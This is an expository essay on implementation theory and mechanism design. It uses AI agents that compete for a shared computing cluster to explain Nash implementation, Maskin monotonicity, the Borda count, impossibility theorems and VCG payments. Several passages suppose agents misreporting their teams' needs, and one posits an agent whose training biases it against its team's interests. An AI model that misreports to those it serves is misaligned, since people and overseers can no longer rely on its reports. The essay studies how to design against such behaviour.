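# Which moral objectives can incentive design implement among strategic AI agents

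## What it means to implement a moral objective

Implementation theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies which goals a designer can reach by setting the rules of a game when the players want different things and know facts the designer does not. It is part of mechanism design, a field the economist Leonid Hurwicz founded in the 1960s and 1970s. Its usual subjects are auctions, elections, regulation and the supply of public goods such as clean air. The goal can also be moral, such as producing the most welfare or protecting whoever is worst off, and the players can be AI systems that act for people.

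### Three agents and one cluster

Suppose three AI agents, A, B and C, each act for a different team of engineers at the same company, and the teams share one computing cluster. A block of chips is free tonight, and the company's administrator wants to allocate it well by some standard, but does not know what the teams need. Asking the agents is not enough, because each wants the chips for its own team and can misreport that team's needs. Agent A might claim that its team has a deadline tomorrow morning only because it has learned that teams with deadlines get chips.

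An *agent* is a player that chooses its actions to get outcomes it prefers. In this example, an *outcome* specifies who gets which chips, for how long, and who pays whom. The *state* describes all the facts the administrator does not know, above all the agents' preferences. A *social choice rule* F expresses the moral objective formally by assigning to each state θ a set F(θ) of acceptable outcomes. A *mechanism* specifies which messages or actions each agent may choose and which outcome follows from each combination of choices. Giving the block to the highest bidder is a mechanism, and so is drawing lots without asking the agents anything.

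An administrator who knew the state could pick an outcome from F(θ) directly. One who does not know it has to find a mechanism in which the agents' own choices lead to such an outcome, and that requires predicting how they will choose. The standard prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Sometimes a firmer prediction is available, based on dominant strategies. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do, and a mechanism is *truthful*, or strategy-proof, if reporting one's real preferences is a dominant strategy. An agent in a truthful mechanism does not need to predict the others' choices, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it has to predict them correctly. Theorists therefore usually defend Nash equilibrium by assuming that all the agents know the state and only the designer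 does not. Where agents know only their own needs, the usual substitute is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does best on average given its beliefs about the others.

Google already runs something close to this example. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares several hundred thousand machine-learning chips among the company's teams. Administrators hand out credits, software bids on each team's behalf, and prices adjust about once a minute to match demand to supply. According to the paper, the people who allocate chips across the company often lack detailed knowledge of individual workloads, and scarcity drives teams to behave strategically. For one popular chip type, average occupancy was 93% in the marketplace and 75% in a conventional pool of similar size. Higher occupancy is a gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show whether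 the right teams have the chips.

### Why one good equilibrium is not enough

Suppose all three agents know whether team A or team B has the urgent job tonight, but the administrator does not. The rule is that the urgent team gets the block. A simple mechanism is to ask all three agents which team is urgent and go with the majority. Telling the truth is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that changed its answer would be outvoted two to one. But if A is the urgent team and all three answer "B", that is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, use a mechanism of this kind, in which the planner ignores a single dissenter, to show how many untruthful equilibria can exist alongside the truthful one.

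The wrong team can get the block even if A's agent doesn't go along with this. Suppose A answers "A" and B answers "B". C's team gets nothing either way, so C has no reason to favour one answer over the other. If C sides with B, the wrong team gets the block, and no agent can gain by changing only its own answer.

For this reason implementation theorists normally require *full implementation*: in every state, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes the social choice rule accepts. If NE(θ) is the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes in state θ, the requirement is

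NE(θ) = F(θ) for every θ.

Weak implementation still rules out bad equilibria but does not require every acceptable outcome to be reached in some equilibrium. Partial implementation requires only that at least one equilibrium be acceptable, which is all the majority vote achieves. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, notes that partial implementation is usually enough for work that looks for the best mechanism by some numerical criterion, such as revenue. For a moral objective, it seems to offer little assurance, because whether the mechanism protects the worst-off team may depend on what the agents expect of one another.

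Bad equilibria also occur in practice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes auctions of divisible goods in which each bidder bids aggressively for anything less than its expected share. This deters the others from trying to take more, so the bidders split the goods at a very low price. Such implicit collusion has been a serious problem in real auctions, including the British electricity market. Elections can also have bad equilibria. If everyone believes that a candidate cannot win, nobody wants to waste a vote on that candidate, who then loses as expected.

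Full implementation is still possible. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) gives an example in which an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second. Alice and Bob know which of two states holds, but the authority does not.

| | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
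| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

If the authority asks them for the state and flips a coin when they disagree, it gets nowhere. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1, and the coin decides. Maskin's alternative has each of them make one choice, at the same time:

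| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Top | oil | coal |
| Alice plays Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is a dominant strategy for Bob because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice's best reply is Top, and the outcome is oil. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice, Bob's best reply is Right, and the outcome is gas. Neither state has another equilibrium. Coal and nuclear power are never the outcome; they are in the table to make the wrong moves unattractive. Not every rule has such a table, and Maskin's theorem gives the main condition a rule must meet to have one.

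Truthful mechanisms can have bad equilibria, even though honesty is always a best choice in them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Say the block of chips is worth 10 credits to team A, 6 to team B and 2 to team C. If all three bid honestly, A wins and pays 6. But if A bids 0, B bids 12 and C bids 2, B wins and pays 2. To win, A would have to bid above 12 and pay 12 for something worth 10, so it has no reason to change its bid, and C has even less. These bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium, although the block goes to B, which values it at 6, rather than to A, which values it at 10.

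Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, give the two-bidder version of this case and propose a stricter standard. A mechanism securely implements a rule if every agent has a dominant strategy, those strategies produce the right outcome, and every Nash equilibrium produces it as well. They show that a rule can meet this standard only if it is strategy-proof and passes one further test. For any set of reports, if no agent would change its own payoff by switching alone to the truth, those reports must already lead to the outcome that full honesty would give. The auction fails this test because A could switch from 0 to 10, or B from 12 to 6, without changing its own payoff, even though the wrong team holds the block.

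Their results show that if the decision about the cluster is all-or-nothing, no mechanism both meets the secure standard and maximises total value. If the chips can be divided, a mechanism can do both, provided the value of each additional chip falls fast enough that no team should ever take the whole block.

Researchers disagree about how much the bad auction equilibrium matters. A's bid of 0 never does better than an honest bid and sometimes does worse, so a competent bidder has no reason to make it. Maskin and Sjostrom report that specialists in dominant strategies typically worry less about multiple equilibria. Saijo and colleagues counter that in several laboratory experiments on truthful mechanisms, very few human subjects revealed their true values.

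### Five objectives and the information they need

The administrator still has to specify which outcomes are acceptable. A utilitarian rule accepts the outcomes with the greatest total welfare across the teams. A maximin rule accepts those that make the worst-off team as well off as possible. An egalitarian rule accepts those that give the teams equal chips or equal welfare. A desert-based rule gives chips to whoever has earned them, such as the team whose budget paid for the cluster. A rights-based rule lets each team decide some matters that concern it, such as whether its running jobs may be stopped for another team's, regardless of what the other teams prefer.

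Utilitarian and maximin rules are forms of *welfarism*, the view that an outcome should be judged only by how well off individuals are in it. A welfarist must rank two outcomes equally if each team is as well off in one as in the other, even if the chips went to the team that paid for them in one case and to a team that lied in the other. People who care about desert or rights want to distinguish these outcomes. Egalitarians may or may not be welfarists, depending on whether they want to equalise welfare or chips.

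The objectives also differ in the information they use. *Ordinal* information is how an agent ranks outcomes, and *cardinal* information is how strongly it prefers one to another. Maskin and Sjostrom stress that only ordinal rules can be implemented, whatever the mechanism, which rules out utilitarianism and various forms of egalitarianism as usually stated. In the cluster example, suppose the block must go whole to A or to B, with no payments and no lotteries. In one state the block adds 10 units of welfare to team A or 4 to team B; in another it adds 3 to team A or 4 to team B. A utilitarian gives it to A in the first state and to B in the second. But in both states A and B each want the block, and C does not care who gets it. Since the rankings are the same, every equilibrium in one state is an equilibrium in the other, so no mechanism can give the block to A in the first state and to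 B in the second.

Payments loosen the restriction. Once outcomes include credits, an agent's ranking of bundles ("the block for 5 credits" against "no block, no payment") shows how many credits the block is worth to it. But credits don't measure welfare, because a team with a large budget will bid high for chips it hardly needs.

Some moral objectives require an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one agent gains or loses more than another, or is better or worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* separates comparisons of levels (team A is worse off than team B) from comparisons of units (team A gains twice what team B loses). Maximin needs comparisons of levels, and utilitarianism needs comparisons of units. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem began modern social choice theory, held that neither kind is meaningful between persons. Whether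 social choice can do without such comparisons is still disputed. Baccelli's *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022) argues that the claim that they are necessary is false on a narrow reading, but that a revised version of it holds on a broader one. Some rules plainly don't need them, such as an equal split of the chips, which requires no view about who benefits most.

### Whose welfare, and whose payoff

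So far we have treated A, B and C as if they were their teams. Most of economics can take this shortcut because the person making a choice is usually acting for themselves, as a bidder at an auction does, for example. With AI agents, we must distinguish the welfare of the team, which the moral objective is about, from the payoff of the agent, which drives its choices.

Suppose that in the earlier second-price auction, B's training has made it overvalue winning chips. The block is worth 6 credits to team B, but B acts as though it were worth 11. B bids 11, which is truthful given its own payoff, and beats A's bid of 10. The mechanism has worked as the theory predicts, since the block went to the agent with the highest payoff from it. But the block is worth 10 credits to team A, so the outcome loses 4 credits of value by the teams' own valuations.

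Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build this gap into their model. In their examples, an agent picks an action a when the right action is θ. The human's payoff is −(a − θ)², which is highest when the two match. The agent's own payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so left to itself it aims at θ + b, and the designer may not know the bias b. They accept either a literal reading of an AI system's preferences, as something training instilled, or a reading of them as shorthand for behaviour coherent enough to be described as maximising something, which is all the theory requires.

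An agent can also fail its team without being biased. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so a team's share depends partly on which assistant it has. *MarketBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents as market participants, concludes that current agents know too little about their own abilities for their bids to give a market the information it is supposed to collect. A truthful mechanism gives agents a reason to report their beliefs, but it doesn't make those beliefs correct.

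### What the designer can change

The administrator can change the rules, which determine who gets the chips after each combination of messages. The administrator can also use *transfers*, payments of money or credits to or from an agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) writes a mechanism as this pair, a decision rule x and a transfer rule m. Agent i receives its payoff from the decision plus the transfer mᵢ. The transfers cannot add up to more than zero, so the designer cannot buy good behaviour with outside money.

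Current proposals for agent markets mostly use these two instruments. Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, design an auction for faster service from an overloaded language model, with prices that reward honest bids and an automated bidder that works within each user's budget. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, study markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt and the winner pays its own bid. This format is simple but doesn't reward honest bids, and the prompt can go to an agent that values it less than a rival does. Both papers focus on efficiency, while Tomašev and colleagues have a more openly moral aim. They suggest giving every user the same budget of virtual currency and letting agents bid for shared computing power on their users' behalf. The idea comes from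 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considers a division successful if nobody would prefer another person's bundle, including any leftover currency.

The remaining instrument is the agents' own preferences. A company that trains its own agents can change what they want through training rewards, whereas a government auctioning radio spectrum has to accept the bidders' preferences as they are. Tomašev and colleagues note that a fair allocation among AI agents could come from the process or from agents with a built-in aversion to inequity. The administrator of the cluster may be able to try both.

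## Choosing one option by vote

Suppose the budget covers one upgrade to the cluster this year. Plan a adds memory, plan b speeds up the network and plan c adds storage. Five AI agents, each representing a different team, know how all the teams rank the plans, but the administrator doesn't. The administrator can set the rules but cannot retrain the agents, and no credits can change hands, so a team that loses out gets nothing in return. An election has the same structure.

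### The Borda count and monotonicity

The administrator might want the plan that does best across all five rankings taken together. One way to define "best" is the Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With three plans, each agent gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last, and the plan with the most points wins. Consider two possible states:

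| | Three agents rank | Two agents rank | Points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | a, b, c | b, c, a | a 6, b 7, c 2 | b |
| State 2 | a, b, c | b, a, c | a 8, b 7, c 0 | a |

The only difference is that two agents have swapped c and a, both of which they rank below b. Those two agents still rank b first, and the other three still rank it second, behind a and ahead of c. Yet b goes from winning to losing, because the swap gives two extra points to a.

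The Borda count therefore violates *Maskin monotonicity*. A monotonic rule that accepts an outcome in one state must also accept it in any other state where it has not fallen, against any alternative, in any agent's ranking. To put this formally, let Lᵢ(x, θ) be the set of outcomes that agent i ranks no higher than x in state θ. Then F is monotonic if

x ∈ F(θ) and Lᵢ(x, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, θ′) for every agent i together imply x ∈ F(θ′).

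Maskin proved in 1977 that every rule implementable in Nash equilibrium is monotonic. Suppose a mechanism implements F, and F accepts x in state θ. Then some combination of messages m is a Nash equilibrium in θ and leads to x. Since m is an equilibrium, agent i cannot reach an outcome it prefers to x by changing only its own message, so every outcome it can reach this way lies in Lᵢ(x, θ). Now suppose the state changes to θ′ without x falling in any agent's ranking. Those outcomes all lie in Lᵢ(x, θ′) too, so no agent has a reason to change its message, and m is still an equilibrium in θ′. Full implementation requires F to accept every equilibrium outcome, so F accepts x in θ′.

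In the Borda example, any mechanism with an equilibrium that leads to b in state 1 has the same equilibrium in state 2, where b is the wrong outcome. Weak implementation fails too, because b is the only acceptable outcome in state 1, so some equilibrium there has to lead to it.

The energy rule from Maskin's lecture passes the test because oil, which wins in state 1 and loses in state 2, falls below coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking. Maskin then alters the example so that Alice only swaps coal and nuclear power, her two least favourite fuels, while the authority wants oil in one state and nuclear power in the other. Oil does not fall in anyone's ranking, so no mechanism can implement the altered rule.

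Plurality rule, which picks the option with the most first places, also fails. Suppose three of seven agents rank a first, two rank b first, and two rank c first, b second and a last. Plan a wins. If the last two agents move b above c, b wins by four to three, even though a is still last in their rankings. Maskin and Sjostrom report that with three or more options, plurality rule, the Borda count and Copeland's rule (which counts head-to-head victories) are not even weakly implementable.

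The Borda count fails because it takes account of how strongly agents seem to prefer one option to another, which is also what makes it morally attractive. When two agents rank b first, c second and a third, the count treats the gap between b and a as a sign that they much prefer b to a. But an agent in a Nash equilibrium compares the current outcome only with those it could get by acting differently. If the outcome is already b, how the agent ranks c against a doesn't affect its behaviour.

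Lotteries partly solve this problem. If a mechanism leaves a small chance that a or c will win, the two agents' choice between those plans can affect the outcome, and the designer can learn from it. Serrano (2003) notes in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* that essentially every ordinal rule can be approximately implemented this way. The administrator would have to accept a small chance of the wrong upgrade, though.

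### A mechanism for three or more agents

Monotonicity is necessary but not quite sufficient. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) proved that a monotonic rule is implementable if there are at least three agents and it satisfies *no veto power*, which requires F to accept any outcome that all the agents, or all but one, rank first. The proof constructs a single mechanism, now called the canonical mechanism, that works for every such rule.

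With five agents, it runs as follows. Each agent announces a plan, a state (that is, a full list of everyone's rankings) and a whole number from 1 to 5. The outcome depends on how far the announcements agree:

1. If all five announce the same plan and state, and F accepts that plan in that state, the plan wins.
2. If four agents announce such a pair and one dissents, the dissenter gets the plan it names only if, in the state the other four announced, it ranks that plan no higher than theirs. Otherwise the four get their plan.
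3. In every other case, the administrator adds the five numbers and divides by 5. The remainder picks the agent whose plan wins, with a remainder of 0 standing for agent 5.

It is an equilibrium for everyone to announce the true state and the same acceptable plan. A dissenter can get only plans that it truly ranks no higher than the agreed one, so it gains nothing.

Monotonicity ensures that agreement on a false state breaks down if it leads to an unacceptable plan. Suppose all five agents announce plan x and state θ, but the true state is θ*, where F does not accept x. Since F accepts x in θ but not in θ*, monotonicity implies that x has fallen in some agent's ranking. That agent ranks some plan y no higher than x in θ but strictly above x in θ*. The agent gains by dissenting and naming y, because the second rule then selects y.

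For example, suppose F rejects a plan only when there is another plan that everyone prefers. All five teams prefer the faster network (b) to the storage (c), but their agents falsely announce that agent 1 ranks c first, and they all name c. Agent 1 can dissent and ask for b. According to the others' announcements, agent 1 prefers c to b, so its request shows that the report is false.

This leaves cases without full agreement. Under the third rule, any agent that knows the other four numbers can choose its own number to make itself the winner. If four agents agree and one dissents, any of the four can trigger the third rule by announcing something different. Either way, at least four of the five agents could each get their favourite plan. If the combination is an equilibrium, these agents must therefore already have their favourite, and the no-veto-power condition guarantees that F accepts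 the plan.

The agents must supply a great deal of information. With three plans and no ties, each agent has six possible rankings, so each of five agents must choose among 6⁵ = 7,776 possible states. Maskin and Sjostrom cite a simplification in which each agent reports only its own ranking and one neighbour's. They add that such mechanisms are not meant to be realistic, and that in practice one would look for something much simpler.

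### When four teams outvote one

The no-veto-power condition can be morally troubling. Suppose four of the five teams rank plan b first, but b requires wiping the fifth team's stored data. A rule that satisfies the condition must accept b, regardless of what it does to the fifth team.

The administrator might prefer a consent rule, which accepts a plan only if every team ranks it at least as high as making no upgrade. This rule violates the no-veto-power condition because it gives each team a veto, but it is monotonic. If an accepted plan does not fall relative to any other option in any team's ranking, every team still ranks it at least as high as making no upgrade, so the rule still accepts it.

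Maskin and Sjostrom show that the consent rule is still implementable with three or more agents. In the canonical mechanism, the problem case is one where agent 5 dissents and gets b, and the other four are delighted with b. But agent 5 could have asked for "no upgrade" instead. The others' agreed plan had to be acceptable in the state they announced, so in that state agent 5 ranks "no upgrade" no higher than the plan, and the second rule would grant the request. If agent 5 really prefers no upgrade to b, it will ask for that, so b is not an equilibrium outcome.

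Not every rule contains such a safe option. In general, the designer has to find outcomes that a dissenter might settle for and everyone else would rank first, but that F rejects, and remove them from the list of outcomes the dissenter can get. If the rule still passes the monotonicity test with these shorter lists, and all strict rankings are possible, it is implementable. Maskin and Sjostrom report a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin for rules that treat all plans alike, regardless of their names. With three or more agents and all strict rankings possible, such a rule is implementable if and only if it is monotonic.

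### The trouble with the number game

Many theorists object to the canonical mechanism's third rule, which they call a modulo game. The proof above assumes that each agent picks a definite message. If agents can randomise, the mechanism can have other equilibria, some of them bad.

Suppose that, under the consent rule, the five agents announce five different states, and each names its favourite plan and picks its number at random. The first four agents favour b, and agent 5 favours "no upgrade". Because the other agents' numbers are random, every remainder is equally likely whatever number an agent picks, so no agent can raise its chance of winning. No agent can restore agreement on its own either. This is therefore an equilibrium, and the fifth team loses its data four times in five.

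An older variant, the integer game, lets each agent name any whole number, and the highest number wins. This removes the bad equilibrium because the game has no equilibrium at all, since a losing agent can always name a higher number. But the theory then gives no prediction of what agents would do if they ended up playing it. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) refers to critiques of such "tail-chasing devices" and constructs a finite mechanism without them, though the mechanism needs lotteries and transfers.

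The objection weakens only the positive half of Maskin's result. The proof that implementable rules must be monotonic does not use a number game and covers every mechanism. A designer can therefore rule out Nash implementation for any rule that is not monotonic, but still has to find a mechanism that agents could sensibly play when the rule is monotonic. This is easy for some rules, as the two-by-two table for Alice and Bob shows.

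### Rules that pass, and how little they settle

The *weak Pareto rule* accepts a plan unless there is another plan that every agent strictly prefers. The rule is monotonic because if it accepts x, then for each alternative y, some agent ranks x at least as high as y. If x does not fall relative to any other plan in any agent's ranking, that agent still ranks x at least as high as y, so the rule still accepts x. The rule also satisfies no veto power, because if even one agent ranks a plan first, no other plan can be strictly better for everyone. The weak Pareto rule is therefore implementable with three or more agents.

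It does very little to settle which option is morally best. In both states of the Borda example, it rejects c, because everyone prefers b to c, and accepts both a and b. With twenty plans and five agents with different favourites, it would accept all five favourites and possibly other plans. It would also accept b in the wiped-data case. Which acceptable plan wins depends on the equilibrium the agents happen to play.

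The word "weak" is essential. The ordinary Pareto standard also rejects x if some plan is better for one agent and no worse for the others, and no monotonic rule always meets that standard if agents can be indifferent between plans. Maskin and Sjostrom's short proof starts from a state where the agents disagree about which plan is best and the rule accepts x. Some agent j prefers another plan y to x. If all the other agents become indifferent between x and y and nothing else changes, x has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic rule must still accept it. But y is now better for j and just as good for the others, so the ordinary standard rejects x.

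If at least three plans can win and agents can have any combination of strict rankings, a monotonic rule that always names exactly one plan is dictatorial, meaning that one agent's favourite always wins. Serrano proves this by following the winner through a series of states. He first shows that a plan winning in one state must also win in every state where all agents rank it first, because moving to such a state cannot lower it in any agent's ranking.

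Start with all agents ranking a first and b last, so that a wins. Then raise b to the top of one agent's ranking after another. By the end b wins, so there must be an agent j at which the winner switches from a to b. With three plans, the argument runs through these states:

| Step | Agents before j | Agent j | Agents after j | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a, b, c | a, c, b | a |
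| 2 | b, a, c | b, a, c | a, c, b | b |
| 3 | b, c, a | b, a, c | c, a, b | b |
| 4 | b, c, a | a, b, c | c, a, b | a |
| 5 | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, a, b | a |
| 6 | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, b, a | a |

Steps 1 and 2 show the switch. Between steps 2 and 3, b falls in no agent's ranking, so it still wins. In step 4, agent j puts a back on top. Plan c cannot win, because it would then also have won in step 3, and b cannot win, because it would then also have won in step 1. Plan a therefore wins. In step 5, a has not fallen in any agent's ranking, so it wins again.

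In step 6, the agents after j swap a and b. If c won now, it would also have won in step 5. If b won, it would still win after agent j moved c to the top, since j already ranked b last. But everyone would then rank c first, so c would have to win. So a wins, although every agent except j ranks it last. In any other state where j ranks a first, every agent ranks a at least as high as here, so a wins there too.

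The same argument shows that each of the other plans also has an agent who can make it win by ranking it first. This must be the same agent for every plan. If two plans had different agents, and each agent ranked their own plan first, both plans would have to win, but only one can.

The proof depends on plan c, and the result is false with only two plans. If an odd number of agents with strict rankings vote between a and b, majority rule always produces one winner, is monotonic and satisfies no veto power. The result also depends on all rankings being possible. Suppose the plans differ only in the length of the cluster's nightly maintenance window, and each team likes a plan less the further its window is from the team's ideal length. The administrator can ask each team for its ideal and choose the middle one. If the ideals are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 hours, the window lasts 4 hours. The team that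 wants 8 hours gains nothing by asking for 20, because the middle value stays at 4. Asking for less than 4 could only shorten the window.

### What Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem imply

Two famous impossibility theorems come close to these results, and it's easy to draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Arrow's theorem concerns methods that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into one group ranking. Arrow required two properties. First, if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y. Second, the group's order of x and y must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more options, only a dictatorship has both. The Borda count lacks the second. In the first table, each agent orders a and b the same way in both states, yet b gets more points than a in state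 1 and fewer in state 2.

*The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) describes the natural link between group rankings and implementation, which is to choose the top-ranked option. But Arrow's theorem doesn't show that implementation is impossible because, as Serrano points out, Arrow's work did not take incentives into account. The problem Arrow identified would remain even if the administrator knew every agent's preferences.

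An administrator who only has to choose an upgrade also doesn't need a complete group ranking. In state 1 of the Borda example, the comparisons behind the weak Pareto rule place plan b above plan c, because everyone prefers b, while plan a is tied with both. The rule is implementable even though these comparisons don't form a consistent ranking, where two plans tied with a third would also be tied with each other.

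Arrow's theorem no longer rules out non-dictatorial methods, including adding up welfare, if the group ranking can use information about how strongly people prefer one option to another and compare those strengths between people. But only ordinal rules are implementable, so the administrator cannot use that information to choose among upgrades unless the agents' rankings reflect it in some way.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the 1970s. It applies to rules that always name one winner, allow at least three options to win, and let agents submit any strict ranking. If honest reporting is always a dominant strategy under such a rule, the rule is dictatorial.

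The Borda count again shows the problem. In state 2, a wins by 8 points to 7. If one of the two agents with the ranking b, a, c reports b, c, a instead, a and b tie at 7. If a coin toss settles ties, the false report raises b's chance of winning from zero to one half. Borda knew about such tactics and, as Maskin and Sjostrom recount, meant his method only for "honest men".

The theorem rules out only mechanisms with dominant strategies. Using Nash equilibrium instead helps with rules that accept several outcomes, as the weak Pareto rule shows, but not with rules that always name one winner, at least when all strict rankings are possible. Take a truthful rule under which x wins, and change one agent's ranking. If the winner becomes y, the agent must have ranked x above y before the change and y above x afterwards, because otherwise it would have gained by misreporting in one case or the other.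 The winner therefore changes only if x falls below another option in that agent's ranking. Repeating this for each agent in turn shows that every truthful rule is monotonic. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the converse also holds here, so monotonic rules, like truthful ones, must be dictatorial.

The theorem does not show how often lying benefits an agent, or whether agents will find a lie that works. A team of engineers might never work out how to manipulate a Borda count over twenty plans, but it would be unwise to assume that a capable AI agent that knows the other teams' rankings would also fail. Using stricter predictions of behaviour than Nash equilibrium enlarges the set of implementable rules, but it requires more confidence about how agents reason.

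### Two agents

*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) recounts that Hurwicz and the economist David Schmeidler showed in 1978 that if there are only two agents and all strict rankings are possible, any rule that is both weakly Pareto efficient and Nash-implementable must be dictatorial, even if it can accept several outcomes. An administrator with two teams and a list of upgrades can therefore implement an efficient rule or one that gives both teams some influence, but not a rule that does both.

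Maskin and Sjostrom prove that, for any plan a, one of the two agents must be able to get a whatever message the other sends. Otherwise, some pair of messages would produce a plan x, and neither agent could get a instead by changing only its own message. If both agents ranked a first and x second, neither could improve on x, so x would be an equilibrium outcome even though both preferred a, which violates weak Pareto efficiency.

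Suppose agent 1 can always get plan a and agent 2 can always get plan b. If agent 1 ranks a first and agent 2 ranks b first, there is no equilibrium, because whichever agent does not have its favourite can get it by changing its message. So a single agent must be able to get every plan on the list, and that agent is a dictator.

A mechanism has to make it unprofitable to depart from the intended equilibrium. Maskin explains that a third agent makes such a difference because, when two agents agree, the designer can identify the third as the one who departed. If there are only two agents and they contradict each other, the designer cannot tell who is at fault and has to choose an outcome that deters both.

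The energy example has such outcomes. If Alice acts as though the state were 2 while Bob acts as though it were 1, the table gives nuclear power, and neither would gain by deviating alone to get it. The authority can rely on this because it knows that only two states are possible. If the agents could rank the fuels in any order, it could not count on having a fuel that deters both. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) cites later results showing that two-agent implementation is possible under restrictions, including some for outcomes that vary continuously, like quantities of a good. If the two agents are dividing goods that both want more of, the designer can always threaten to leave them with nothing.

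## Maximising total welfare

Suppose a utilitarian administrator has to choose between two options, X and Y. Agent A's team gains only from X, while B's and C's teams gain only from Y. The size of the gains depends on the state:

| | A's gain from X | B's gain from Y | C's gain from Y | Utilitarian choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | X (10 against 2) |
| State 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Y (20 against 1) |

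The rankings are the same in both states, so every mechanism without payments or lotteries fails to maximise welfare in at least one state, as in the earlier example of the block of chips. A majority vote picks Y in both states, which loses 8 units of welfare in state 1.

Stronger predictions of behaviour let a designer implement many rules that violate Maskin monotonicity, either by having the agents move in turn or by assuming that they avoid choices that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. But Maskin and Sjostrom point out that even these methods can implement only ordinal rules, so they don't help with maximising total welfare.

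### What lotteries reveal

A designer can use lotteries to measure how strongly an agent prefers one option to another, at least on that agent's own scale. Suppose there is also a compromise, Z, and in state 1 A's team gains 10 from X, 7 from Z and nothing from Y. If A maximises expected welfare, it prefers Z to a gamble between X and Y when the chance of X is below 70%, and prefers the gamble when the chance is above 70%. From this switching point, the designer learns that Z lies 70% of the way from Y to X on A's scale.

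The designer can't learn from this how A's gains compare with B's. If A's gains are 1, 0.7 and 0 instead, A still switches at 70%. Suppose B and C value Z halfway between X and Y in both states. Every agent then makes the same choices among lotteries in both states, but X has the highest total gain in state 1 (10, against 8 for Z and 2 for Y) and Y has the highest in state 2 (20, against 10.7 for Z and 1 for X).

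The administrator could put the teams on a common scale by scoring each team's least preferred option 0 and its favourite 1, and then add up the scores for each option. Y would win in both states, with 2 points against 1.7 for Z and 1 for X. But this method assumes that every team has the same amount at stake, which is false in state 1. The lotteries provide no evidence for that assumption, so the administrator has to defend it on other grounds.

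### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

A mechanism that uses payments can distinguish the two states. If one credit is worth one unit of welfare to every team, A will pay 2 credits to have X rather than Y in state 1, but not in state 2.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, uses payments to find the option with the greatest total value. It assumes *quasi-linear* payoffs, meaning that agent i's payoff is its value for the chosen option minus its payment, vᵢ(x) − pᵢ. Each agent reports a value for every option. The mechanism chooses the option x* with the highest total reported value and charges agent i

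pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*).

The first term is the most value the other agents could get without i, and the second is the value they actually get. Each agent therefore pays for the loss its report causes the others.

Suppose X is worth 10 credits to A, while Y is worth 4 to B and 5 to C. If all three report honestly, X wins by 10 to 9. Without A, Y would have won, giving B and C a total of 9, so A pays 9. B and C pay nothing, because X would have won without either of them.

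If B reports 6 instead of 4, Y wins by 11 to 10. Without B, X would have won and given the others 10. Under Y they get only C's 5, so B pays the difference of 5. Y is worth only 4 to B, so B would have done better to report honestly.

Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Agent i's payoff equals its own value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for it, minus a term that i cannot affect. If i reports honestly, the mechanism maximises the sum of the first two parts, so i cannot gain by misreporting. They add that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy, always chooses an efficient option and charges losers nothing.

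For a single item, VCG is the second-price auction, so it has the same bad Nash equilibria. The prediction that it maximises total value depends on agents playing their dominant strategies, which language models may not do.

### Where the payments go

In the example, A gains 10 from X and pays 9. If those 9 credits disappear, the three teams together gain only 1, whereas choosing Y without payments would have given them 9. A utilitarian therefore has to ask who receives the payments. If the credits are real money that the company can spend well, little welfare is lost.

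Giving A's payment to B and C would weaken their incentive to be honest. Suppose they split it equally, so that each receives 4.5 when everyone reports honestly. If B reports 4.9 instead of 4, X still wins, but A now pays 9.9 and B receives 4.95.

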